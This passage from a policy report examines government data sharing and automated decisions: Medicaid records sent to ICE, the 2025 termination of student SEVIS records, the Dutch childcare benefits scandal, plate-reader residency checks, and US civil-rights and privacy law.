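| July 2026 | CMS sends the same file to ICE again by mistake | Deletion by the sender: CMS could still send it |
| July 2026 | ICE finds that half a dozen users still have the January file | Deletion by the recipient: nobody had found every copy |

The states spent more than two months trying to learn whom the January file covered, and the California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the replies. On February 20 the government's lawyers wrote that ICE had based its requests on its own removal cases and was still working out how the order applied to unusual cases in the "large and complex data set". In March they said that CMS had sent data on people listed in T-MSIS as noncitizens.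 If both statements are right, CMS sent ICE data on far more people than ICE had asked about.

In March the lawyers added that ICE could filter the file to find people under a final order of removal, which is one with no administrative appeal left. This is a good criterion because staff can look up the order. But Chhabria's injunction forbade CMS to send protected records, so a filter at ICE would come too late. It would limit which records officers could use, but ICE would still hold the rest.

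The government's strongest defence is that the data did no known harm. Its lawyers said in February and March that ICE had not loaded the file into the systems officers use and that they had asked ICE to quarantine it, and in late March they offered to delete it. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that on April 30 the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Judge Chhabria clarified his order. In late May, after officials admitted that CMS had shared more than the order allowed, Chhabria temporarily paused the sharing.

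The quarantine was probably too narrow, because it focused on ICE's enforcement databases, and files can also be stored in an employee's folder, in a chat or on a contractor's server. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, declared in July that staff had deleted the file CMS sent by mistake. A day later he reported that a broader search had found the half-dozen users with the January version. He knew of no other copies but said it was technically difficult to guarantee ICE had found them all.

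CMS made its July mistake while sending data from states outside the lawsuit. Such a mistake was more likely because one database had two sets of rules, so staff had to separate records by state as well as by immigration status. Deleting ICE's copy could not stop CMS from sending the file again.

### Palantir and ELITE

The Palantir transfer worried the states partly because Palantir, a data-analysis firm, operates ELITE, an app that ICE agents use to see the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. In an app like this, a record created to pay a hospital could help an officer choose which house to visit. An error in the data could send officers to a lawful resident's home, and even a visit to the correct address could affect other people who live there.

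Nobody has shown that the January file reached ELITE. Palantir told NPR that customers control their own data, that its employees use the data only to help integrate and analyse them, and that the file was purged on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials had confirmed the purge, they were told that ICE had sent the data over Teams and that the copy in the chat was gone. The file could have been downloaded before it was deleted from the chat. The states also obtained a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

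The states have a request and the company's word, which are decent evidence that Palantir tried to comply. A list of everyone who opened or downloaded the file would be better evidence, and a chat is a poor place to keep such a list. ICE could have avoided the problem by leaving the file in one restricted folder and letting named Palantir staff work on it there.

### Who counts as lawfully residing

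Much of the 2026 dispute was about the meaning of "not lawfully residing". The states wanted a plain list of protected groups, including permanent residents, visa holders, refugees and asylum applicants. The government replied in February that having a legal immigration benefit does not completely settle whether someone is in the country legally, since even a permanent resident can face removal after a crime. The states answered that such people remain lawful residents until somebody decides their case. The states' reading is better for a disclosure rule, because almost any noncitizen could in theory lose their status, and a rule based on that possibility would protect very few.

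In July the Justice Department asked Chhabria to widen the order, potentially to every immigrant without permanent status. Instead, he ruled on September 3, 2026 that ICE may not get the Medicaid data of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's article *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about disclosing data on two groups with temporary permission to stay, saying "They are here lawfully". Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) protects some people who came to the country as children, and Temporary Protected Status covers people from countries that the government considers unsafe to return to.

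According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, Chhabria ordered the parties to agree on the injunction's proper scope and said he was unsure how it should apply to people with DACA.

Negotiators could avoid much argument by agreeing to share data only on people with final removal orders. ICE would receive data on fewer people, since many without lawful status have no such order and the injunction already lets CMS share their data. But an employee can check an order's date and whether a court has suspended it, while two sets of lawyers and a federal judge spent most of a year on the meaning of "lawfully residing" and have not fully settled it.

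### Whether patients stay away

The states mainly argue that patients who fear ICE will avoid care they need and are entitled to. The evidence comes from surveys and statements by officials, which do not show how many patients have avoided care because of data sharing.

In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, 51% of immigrant adults were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might pass their information to immigration authorities. Fourteen percent said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration-related concerns, including 48% of those who were probably undocumented.

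The survey took place before CMS published its November notice. Its question about avoiding care covered all immigration worries, including raids and arrests, and respondents could also count a relative who avoided care. The 48% therefore does not measure how many people avoided care because of data sharing. But if data sharing accounted for only a tenth of it, nearly one in twenty of these adults would still have skipped care for that reason or had a relative who did.

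Medicaid officials from California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware and representatives of health providers gave sworn statements for the states. They described immigrants leaving the programme, less use of emergency and preventive care, and unpaid hospital bills. These witnesses know the problem at first hand, but they testified for one side of a lawsuit. Chhabria accepted their evidence as showing likely irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that in September 2026, in a separate case, a New York judge refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' data with DHS and other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown such harm. Better figures on these effects could matter in later cases.

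Enrolment data could help show whether sharing Medicaid records with immigration authorities deters families from coverage, though no published count seems to isolate the effect. A state could compare citizen children in immigrant families with other citizen children before and after June 2025, much as Camp and colleagues compared school absences. Any fall in enrolment could have other causes, because raids intensified in the same period and CMS began in August 2025 to send states monthly lists of patients whose status they should verify. NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* describes a director whose staff reviewed everyone on such a list and found them all still eligible. People can lose coverage during these checks because of missed paperwork, even if fear plays no part.

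A better test would compare counties on either side of a border between a plaintiff state and a state outside the lawsuit, where raids might be similar but legal protection differs. The comparison would work only if families knew which rule applied to them, and their own states often knew little. The Minnesota Department of Human Services told its members what the order allowed but had received no details of how the federal government would carry it out. The National Health Law Program (2026), a legal advocacy group, sued in April, alleging that the agencies had never disclosed the full scope of the sharing. Researchers may also have to wait until about 2028 for the federal data on 2026, but state agencies could publish their own counts now.

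### Making a narrow file

A safer method would have ICE send CMS the names and birth dates of people under a final removal order. CMS would search its Medicaid records for them and return an address for each match, and ICE would receive nothing about anyone else.

Matching records by name and birth date can also identify the wrong person. Suppose 5,000 people in T-MSIS share the roofer's full name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. The chance that at least one of them has the same birth date as the roofer is about 20%. CMS should therefore require a third fact, such as a previous address or a Social Security number if there is one, and return nothing when the match is doubtful. It can compare this fact on its own computers without adding a field to the file it returns.

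Someone should then check a random sample before the file is sent. If 300 rows contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Even that may be too high for a large file, since 1% of three million rows is 30,000 people. But the check takes little work and would expose a gross error. If 5% of the rows in the January file concerned people whom the order protected, a check of 300 rows would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all of them.

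The following checklist is for anybody who has to answer a request for records, including a school district or a county hospital.

1. **Who is asking?** Get the request in writing, with the name of a responsible official and of every contractor who will see the data.
2. **On what authority?** Find the law and read whether it requires the disclosure or only permits it. If the disclosure breaks an earlier promise, publish the change and the reasons before sending anything.
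3. **About whom?** Define the group by a fact that staff can look up, such as a final removal order. If the request uses a broader label, ask the requester to name the people.
4. **Which fields?** List each one and what the requester needs it for. Refuse open-ended phrases such as "other information case by case".
5. **Which records are off limits?** Mark the states, programmes and groups that a court order or local law protects, and keep them out of the working copy.
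6. **Who separates the file?** The sender does, before the transfer. If it cannot tell permitted records from protected ones, it sends neither.
7. **Who checks it?** A second person compares a random sample with the request and with current records, and can stop the transfer.
8. **How does it travel?** Use one restricted folder with a log of every download, and ban copies by email or chat.
9. **Who else may have it?** Name the permitted recipients in the agreement and require written consent for any addition.
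10. **When does it disappear?** Set a date. Every person in the download log confirms deletion, and the sender deletes the prepared file too.
11. **What if something goes wrong?** Agree in advance who must report a mistake and how quickly. Stop all further transfers until someone has found the cause.

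## Telling people and letting them contest a decision

A disclosure checklist relies on the sender's staff to notice mistakes. The person described in the record can often spot one immediately, because she knows that she never lived at a listed address or that prosecutors dropped a listed charge. If an institution acts before telling her, it can't use that knowledge in its decision.

To contest an automated decision, a person needs to know it was made, see the record behind it, know the rule that turned the record into an action, reach a human who can reverse it, and lose nothing while the challenge is pending. The case of Leila, the hypothetical pupil whose three absences triggered a warning letter, can illustrate all five.

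| Need | What would meet it in Leila's case |
|---|---|
| Notice | A letter or call in a language her mother understands, before anyone considers a fine |
| The record | The three dates, and the code the clerk entered for each |
| The rule | The threshold of three unexcused absences in a term, and the list of accepted excuses |
| A human able to reverse it | Someone who can change the code and take Leila off the attendance officer's list |
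| No loss meanwhile | No fine, summons or disclosure to the police until her mother has had an answer |

Meeting only some of these needs may achieve nothing. If Leila's mother learns the rule but not the dates, she can't tell which absences to explain. If she knows both but the clerk she reaches can only pick from the menu, her explanation changes nothing. Some laws guarantee some of the five, but a school or hospital can offer them all without waiting to be required to.

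### How data matching links the wrong people

To match records, an agency first chooses which facts must agree. A number issued to one person, such as a Social Security number, works best unless someone has mistyped it or used another person's. Many recent immigrants have no such number, so agencies use name and date of birth instead.

The risk that two strangers share a name and birth date depends heavily on how common the name is. Suppose 1,000 foreign students have the same full name, a police database lists 200 other people with that name, and all of them were born within the same 12 years. There are 4,383 possible birth dates, so each student has about a 4.6% chance of sharing one with a stranger in the database. The system would link about 46 students to somebody else's police record. If the database held only two people with the name, each student's chance would be about 0.05%. About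 a fifth of South Koreans have the surname Kim, so matching by name and birth date can produce many more errors for Koreans than for a group with more varied names. Birth dates are also less useful for telling refugees apart, because officials often enter January 1 for people who have no birth certificate.

Transliteration causes both false matches and missed matches. Soundex, an American method patented in 1918, reduces a surname to its first letter and a code for the later consonants, so that a search finds different spellings of one name. It gives Li, Liu, Lu, Luo and Lee the same code, although most of these are different names, but it gives Zhang and Chang different codes, although they can be two spellings of the same Chinese name. A loose matching rule will therefore link strangers, while a strict one will miss the right person, who may then lose a benefit because the office cannot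 confirm her income.

A system can also link a person to the right record when that record is out of date. The database may still list an arrest after prosecutors have dropped the case, or an address the family left years ago. Asking the person will probably catch these errors, but comparing names more carefully will not.

### The student records that ICE ended in 2025

In mid-March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security began checking some 1.3 million international students against the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database. Bloomberg Tax reports that a team of 10 to 20 employees ran the names. The search produced about 16,000 matches, and about 6,400 remained after staff discarded the false ones, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. About six in ten of the first matches were therefore wrong. Staff caught these errors,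 but the count does not show how many others they missed.

A correct match did not mean that a student had committed a crime. NCIC also lists missing persons, crime victims who dealt with the police, and people who were arrested but never charged. The department sent its results to the State Department, which revoked about 3,000 visas and asked for the students' entries to be ended in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), the government's definitive record of who has student status.

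Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, testified that his staff had reviewed the matches case by case, but the emails suggest otherwise for at least part of the process. Mshale's *The US government has a new policy* (2025) describes a spreadsheet of 734 students that went to a Homeland Security official, who replied within 24 hours: "Please terminate all in SEVIS." Even working around the clock, the official would have had about two minutes per student. The judge at the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025) described the exchange as one email that listed the people and another "saying 'get rid of them all'". AIP could not establish whether either department's review had spared anyone.

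A government witness estimated that officials ended about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reports 6,400 terminations, but that is probably the number of hits.

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate of the University of Texas at Arlington, was one of these students. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided her case, *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, in March 2026. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in April 2023, and that case was dismissed in August 2023 after she took an awareness course and did community service. ICE ended her SEVIS record on April 4, 2025. Her university told her the next day, and the State Department soon revoked her visa.

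Bushireddy had none of the five things she needed. The notice came after the decision. It said only that a criminal records check had identified her "and/or" that she had lost her visa, so she had to guess which record ICE meant. Under the regulations, a crime ends a student's status only after a conviction for a violent offence that can carry more than a year in prison, and she had no convictions. Nobody offered to hear her side. She immediately faced losing her right to work and possibly being arrested and deported.

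The match was accurate and up to date, since the officials' spreadsheet had "DISMISSED" beside her charge. Better matching software would not have helped her, because someone would still have had to read the entry and compare it with the rule.

Other students may have been wrongly linked to a database record. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE revoking student visas* describes four students in Michigan who received the same explanation, although they had never been charged with a crime in the United States. An arrest without a charge, a namesake in the database or a revoked visa could each explain their cases, and the wording of the notice fits all three.

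It is harder to tell whether the programme treated some nationalities worse. The six plaintiffs from Rutgers University in *Doe v. Noem* (2025) were all citizens of China or India, but this is weak evidence because about half of America's foreign students come from those two countries, and people who sue together often know one another. Comparing the nationalities of the 6,400 with those of the 1.3 million would be a much better test.

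The remedy came from the courts. Bushireddy sued on April 11, 2025, and ten days later a judge ordered ICE to temporarily restore her record. Judges elsewhere issued similar orders, and ICE then reinstated every record it had ended under the programme. In May a federal judge in California, Jeffrey White, barred the government nationwide from ending the records again and found "no countervailing safety or security concerns". He noted that the great majority of courts had found such students likely to win, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.

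The government argued that Bushireddy should have used the Privacy Act, under which people can ask a federal agency to correct its records. But only citizens and permanent residents can sue under that law, so it was useless to people on student visas. The government also argued that ending a SEVIS record did not change anyone's legal status, although Homeland Security told students on its website to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately if their records had been ended. On March 18, 2026, the court ruled that ICE had acted arbitrarily and barred the government from ending her record for any reason not found in statute or regulation.

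Even after this remedy, Bushireddy's visa remained revoked, and no court can review that decision, so if she visits her family she cannot return without a new visa. Her SEVIS record will also permanently show the termination, because ICE says it cannot delete past events. An official could later treat that entry as a warning sign, or a search could flag it. According to AIP's *Developments following reactivations*, the mass terminations have not resumed, but the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after encounters with the police. The department has not disclosed whether an NCIC match alone still leads to revocation.

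### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and calculates the final amount later. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model had learned from earlier applications which features were associated with mistakes, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the applications with the highest risk scores but could not see why the scores were high.

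The harshest treatment came after the risk scoring. The office often stopped payments while it investigated, and parents had to document their costs for past years. If a signature or a small payment was missing, the office could demand the whole year's benefit back, which for many families came to tens of thousands of euros. A fairer model would have spread this treatment more evenly but would not have made it less harsh. Officials also investigated many parents because of the childcare agency they used, without needing a risk score.

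In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

The parents received letters about the decisions but not the reasons for them. Some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. The rule was partly hidden in the model. The people who could have reversed a decision believed that the law required them to recover the full amount, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Families lost income while they contested the decisions. Over several years, a lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed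 the pattern, and parliament then created a compensation scheme.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied to that scheme and officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Estimates of how many parents the office falsely accused of fraud are lower, ranging from the usual figure of about 26,000 to nearly 35,000, probably because the scheme also covers parents whom the office treated too harshly without accusing them. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400.

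The ministry's figures are also good evidence for giving people a proper hearing. Officials first made a quick check of each application and then a full assessment, in which they had more time and information and parents could tell their own story. The full assessment found about 14,740 victims whom the quick check had missed, a third of the total. Another 5,286 parents gave up after the quick check went against them, and nobody knows how many would have qualified. An office that assumes people accept a decision when they stop contesting it will therefore underestimate its errors.

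Compensation is still slow in late 2026. Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim the rest, and about 16,000 of them are waiting for a decision, according to *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), published on December 2 by the Raad van State, the highest administrative court. In these cases the court gives the benefits office two weeks to decide, but admits that this is unrealistic. It has also suspended the penalties for missing that deadline, until June 3, 2027, reasoning that they would not speed up decisions. That may be true, but it leaves parents unable to enforce their right to a timely decision.

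The Dutch government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the senate, that it wants to compensate all parents by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of the extra claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to keep that target within reach. Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, describes a bill from October that would clarify the steps and deadlines for support.

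More people may also become entitled to money. In the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a November ruling that the state is liable for the harm to one victim's children.

### A school place refused because of where a car was parked

School District 126, in the Chicago area, refused to enrol a girl after licence plate readers recorded her mother's car elsewhere overnight. The district would not discuss individual cases, but its *Statement Regarding District Residency Verification Practices* (2026) explains its general method. Like about 200 other districts in the area, it uses CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that combines property records, vehicle information and plate sightings. The district says that trained staff also review leases, utility bills and similar papers, and that no single data source determines the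 outcome.

The district has a legitimate reason to check, since local taxpayers pay for its schools and it borders several other districts. But a plate sighting is weak evidence of where a child lives, because the mother may have lent the car to a relative or been working a night shift.

The pattern of sightings can also mislead, because plate readers miss cars parked where there are no cameras. Suppose a family sleeps at home, on a street without a reader, for 25 nights a month and spends the other five at a grandmother's flat, where a camera records the car each time. The search will return five overnight sightings, all outside the district, and a reviewer who sees only that list may conclude that the family never sleeps at home. To interpret the list, the reviewer needs to know whether any reader covers the home address.

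Illinois law gives a pupil who already attends a school fairly good protection. The board must send the family specific reasons by certified mail, and the family has ten days to request a hearing. Each side must disclose its evidence at least three days before the hearing. The child can stay in school until the case is over. If every step takes the maximum time, a hearing and an appeal to the regional superintendent last about three months.

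The statute sets out this procedure for a pupil "who is attending school in the district", and does not mention a child whom the district turns away at enrolment. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Challenging a school denial based on residency* likewise describes the process as one for removing a child who is already enrolled. A girl refused enrolment may therefore have to miss school, or attend another one, while her mother contests the decision. The clearest gap was the lack of protection against this loss during the dispute. The district's statement announces no reversal and invites families with questions to contact its office, so the remedy depended on the district that had refused her.

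An enrolled pupil's family still takes a financial risk, because tuition builds up during the dispute and they must pay it if they lose. The parent must also prove residence. Illinois Legal Aid Online advises families to request the pupil's complete record, including any material from the investigation, and to bring neighbours or babysitters who have seen the child at home. In a plate-reader case, the family should also ask for the camera locations and every sighting, including any near the home address.

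Some suspicions about where a student lives are correct. In a 2021 case summarised in the Illinois Association of School Boards' *Student Residency* (2021), an appeals court upheld a district's finding that a seventh-grader was not a resident, although her listed address was a few blocks from the school. Late checks can also hurt families. In *Huang v. The Board of Education of the City of Chicago*, the school board told a couple in 2021 that they could owe more than $150,000 for eight years of their children's schooling. Asking the couple about their address earlier would have been kinder, whether or not the board was right.

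### What quick action gains, and what notice costs

The risk of fraud is the best argument for acting before giving notice. In 2013, Dutch journalists reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register briefly, claim benefits and leave. A letter giving these claimants 30 days to explain would have warned the gangs and let them collect another month's payment. The reports gave officials reason to want payments stopped at once, and the harsh treatment of parents grew partly out of that demand.

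Giving families notice before stopping their payments costs an office money, and the office can estimate how much. Suppose it flags 1,000 families who each receive €1,000 a month, and a quarter of the flags are correct. If it waits 30 days, it pays €250,000 to the 250 fraudulent claimants and may never recover most of it. If it stops everyone's payments at once, it saves that money and can repay the 750 honest families later, so stopping first always looks better in its accounts. The accounts don't include the harm to honest families who miss a month's rent or lose a childcare place, which repayment six months later will not undo.

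Shortening the notice period to ten days would cut the office's cost from €250,000 to about €83,000, though a family that needs an interpreter may struggle to answer in time. The office could also withhold only the disputed part of the payment, or keep paying existing claimants while it holds back the first payment on new claims. If it had specific evidence of organised fraud, such as 40 claimants sharing one bank account, it could act at once and hear any objection within days. A high risk score alone should not justify acting before a hearing, because most people with high scores may be honest.

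Speed mattered much less in the student programme. Homeland Security had previously ended students' records on its own initiative only in emergencies, such as a student threatening to kill a teacher, when few people would object to immediate action. Bushireddy's charge was two years old and had already been dismissed. A team of 20 spending an hour on each of the 6,400 cases, to write to the student and read the reply, would have finished in about eight weeks. The government instead had to defend lawsuits across the country and restore thousands of records.

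A school can avoid most of the problem by enrolling the child provisionally while it checks the address. If the family turns out to live elsewhere, the district has lost the cost of a few weeks' teaching, which Illinois law already lets it recover as tuition.

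## Applying civil-rights and privacy law

A parent who gets a notice, sees the record and reaches someone able to reverse the decision may still find that no law forbade it. Under American law, a reviewer has to ask five separate questions about a monitoring system: whether officials singled out a group on purpose, whether a neutral rule burdens one group without justification, whether the police searched lawfully, whether the institution was free to disclose the record, and whether the person affected can sue. Several of the answers changed in 2025 and 2026, so a legal opinion from 2024 is probably out of date.

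### Was a group singled out on purpose?

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds public schools, public hospitals and police forces. Unequal results alone do not violate it. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants, and the Supreme Court held that the challengers also had to prove a discriminatory purpose. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), they must show that officials chose the rule "because of" its effect on the group, not merely "in spite of" it. A school board therefore does not violate the clause by adopting an absence rule that it knows will result in more letters to Somali families, unless it chose the rule for that reason.

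Officials seldom write down a wish to harm a minority, so courts accept circumstantial evidence of intent. *Arlington Heights* (1977), a housing case, lists the main kinds, including the size of the effect, the history of the decision, departures from the usual procedure and what officials said at the time. For a monitoring system, relevant evidence would include the board's minutes, its emails to the vendor, and whether it skipped its normal approval process for the one school where most minority pupils study. A district that filtered pupils by home language as a proxy to find Somali families would still be targeting them on purpose, even if its database had no field for ethnicity.

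If a challenger proves that officials acted because of race, the officials must show that the measure was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which they rarely can. Courts protect people less consistently against discrimination based on immigration status. They usually review state rules against lawful immigrants strictly but give the federal government far more latitude. Undocumented adults have little protection of this kind, but *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) bars states from denying undocumented children a free public education.

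### Does a neutral rule burden one group without justification?

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all public schools and most hospitals. It does not cover religion, so a family that objects to how a school treats Eid absences would have to show that the rule burdens people of a particular national origin, or rely on other laws.

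For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also banned neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. Investigators typically identified a specific practice that harmed one group disproportionately, then asked the institution for a substantial, legitimate reason for it, and finally looked for a less harmful alternative that would serve that reason equally well.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the impact regulations. They could still sue over intentional discrimination, but enforcing the regulations now depended on whether federal agencies were willing to act.

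The agencies have now largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order of April 23, 2025 directed them to make such enforcement a low priority. On December 10 the Justice Department removed impact liability from its own Title VI regulations without inviting public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants and benefits, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The Education Department did the same on July 23, 2026, also without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A September ruling permanently bars the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain impact requirements against Louisiana entities, according to Dickerson's *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (2026). A later administration could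 write new regulations, but that would take time, and it would have to deal with rulings like this one.

In November the Justice and Education Departments also withdrew seven guidance documents, including some on English learners and racial harassment, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). The withdrawal did not repeal the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, which still requires schools to take appropriate action when language barriers keep pupils from taking part in lessons, and pupils can sue under it. An English letter that Leila's mother cannot read is a borderline case, because the Act protects pupils' instruction more clearly than letters to parents.

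State law may fill the gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using methods that have a discriminatory effect based on race, colour, national origin or gender, and it lets people sue. Disabled pupils have a stronger claim under federal law. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies to make reasonable modifications to their rules even when nobody meant harm, and in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) the Supreme Court held that pupils need not prove bad faith. A pupil who keeps getting truancy letters because a disability flares up can therefore ask for a different absence threshold.

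### The argument over impact liability

Automated systems make intent unusually hard to prove. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination, the European term for disparate impact, although its student-finance agency had no data field for ethnicity and auditors found no sign of prejudice among the staff. The agency would probably not have been liable under a rule that punishes only intentional discrimination. In a letter quoted by ABC News, sixty civil-rights and education groups argued that discrimination is not always explicit. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says districts may be more likely to keep a harmful practice if they know that nobody will investigate it.

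The Department of Justice (2025) argues that Title VI, as Congress wrote it, bans only intentional discrimination, and that disparate-impact rules raise constitutional concerns and compliance costs. The Education Department objects that schools practised racial balancing because they feared federal enforcement. Bader (2026) complains in *Education Department Repeals Harmful Disparate-Impact Regulations Used To Undermine School Safety* that unequal discipline rates put districts at risk even if they applied their policies neutrally. These objections are serious because correcting a model for bias can itself create legal risk. Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model's training data by nationality to even out wrong flags, and an American agency that did the same by race could face a disparate-treatment claim.

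This danger depends largely on the remedy. When the St Louis hospital dropped cannabis use and limited prenatal care as reasons for a drug test, the racial gap in testing nearly closed, even though clinicians applied the same list to everyone. The objection is strongest where an investigator infers discrimination from unequal totals, as with suspensions, because people disagree about how much pupils' behaviour differs. It is much weaker when reviewers can count a system's mistakes and designers can fix them without considering anyone's race. Limiting impact liability to such cases would keep most of its benefit and avoid most of the pressure for racial balancing. Institutions would still have to record race to count the mistakes, but that is different from using race to decide individual cases.

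### Was the search lawful?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Watching a car on a public road has not traditionally counted as one, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a phone's location records. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court applied the same reasoning to a few hours of location data held by Google, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

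Neither case involved plate readers, and lower courts disagree about how the two rulings apply to them. On October 1, 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out the evidence in a drug case against Melisa Kyle. A sheriff's deputy had looked up Kyle's car in Flock's national database mainly because it had a California plate, and found about 50 sightings in several states over a month. Hill accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Smalley's *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling* (2026). The excluded evidence included 91 pounds of methamphetamine that the deputy had found in the car, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

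In late November another federal judge, Bill Lewis of Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis described a plate-reader sighting as "a snapshot" of a car on a public road and declined to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *United States v. Porter* that police use of a plate reader was not a search. Trial judges in those states, including Alvin's, must follow that decision unless a higher ruling displaces it.

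In January 2026, before *Chatrie*, a federal judge upheld the network of license plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, but said that such surveillance could violate the Constitution "someday", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk’s License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026). The case is now before the Fourth Circuit appeals court, where the ACLU argues that the cameras collect sensitive location data on people who are not suspected of anything and pool it in linked databases (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*).

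Some of the disagreement may stem from the number of sightings, since "snapshot" describes one sighting well but not 50. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" and admitted the evidence, but warned that police were putting such evidence at risk by not getting warrants. The judge compared the case with earlier ones in which police had found two images of a car, three locations, or about two dozen sightings over ten weeks.

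Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent rulings show the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) considers the challengers unlikely to win. That is the safer forecast for now, since most courts have sided with the police and Hill's ruling does not bind other judges. A school board can still reduce the risk cheaply by limiting how long camera data is kept. At the rate cameras recorded Kyle's car, a seven-day limit would leave about 12 sightings to search instead of 50.

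Proving that evidence was obtained unlawfully may do little for an immigrant parent facing deportation. A criminal defendant can have such evidence excluded, but in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this remedy generally does not apply in deportation hearings.

### Was the disclosure allowed?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses a pupil's education records. There are exceptions for subpoenas, court orders, emergencies and the monitoring of students on visas. According to Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Do schools report student information to immigration?*, these exceptions are limited and do not give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) general access. Before answering a subpoena, a school must usually notify the parents so that they can ask a court to block it. ICE has to go to a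 judge to enforce a subpoena it issues itself, which gives the school time to call a lawyer.

For most families, two other gaps in FERPA matter more than the emergency exception. The first is that schools can publish "directory information" unless parents opt out, and the federal definition includes a pupil's address, date of birth and place of birth. In the study by Camp and colleagues, place of birth was the best field for identifying pupils at risk of deportation. Daily attendance does not count as directory information, so a school can't release Leila's three absences that way. The second gap is that FERPA's definition of education records excludes those that a school's own police unit creates for law enforcement. If a district puts its school police in charge of the plate readers, FERPA probably won't protect the sightings at all.

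A school may also share records with an officer it has designated as a "school official" with a legitimate educational reason to see them. The officer may use the records only for that purpose, so the board should write down the purpose and find out whether the officer's department can open the files.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health records held by most hospitals, doctors and insurers. A school nurse's notes usually fall under FERPA instead, so the same diagnosis may be protected differently at a clinic and at school. HIPAA's privacy rule lets a hospital disclose records without the patient's permission when another law requires it, for child-abuse reports, for public health work such as HIV surveillance, and in response to warrants, court orders and some administrative demands. To help police find a suspect or a missing person, a hospital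 may give them basic facts such as a name, address and date of birth, but not DNA.

Most of these HIPAA exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it. A hospital that hands over an address because "HIPAA allows it" is choosing to do so and should be able to explain why. Where another law does require disclosure, the dispute is over how much that law covers, as it was with the Medicaid records.

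### Can the people affected sue?

A violation is worth little to a family that cannot bring a case, and the main American laws differ sharply on this.

| Law | Can the person sue? | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Yes, under Section 1983 | The Justice Department, in some cases |
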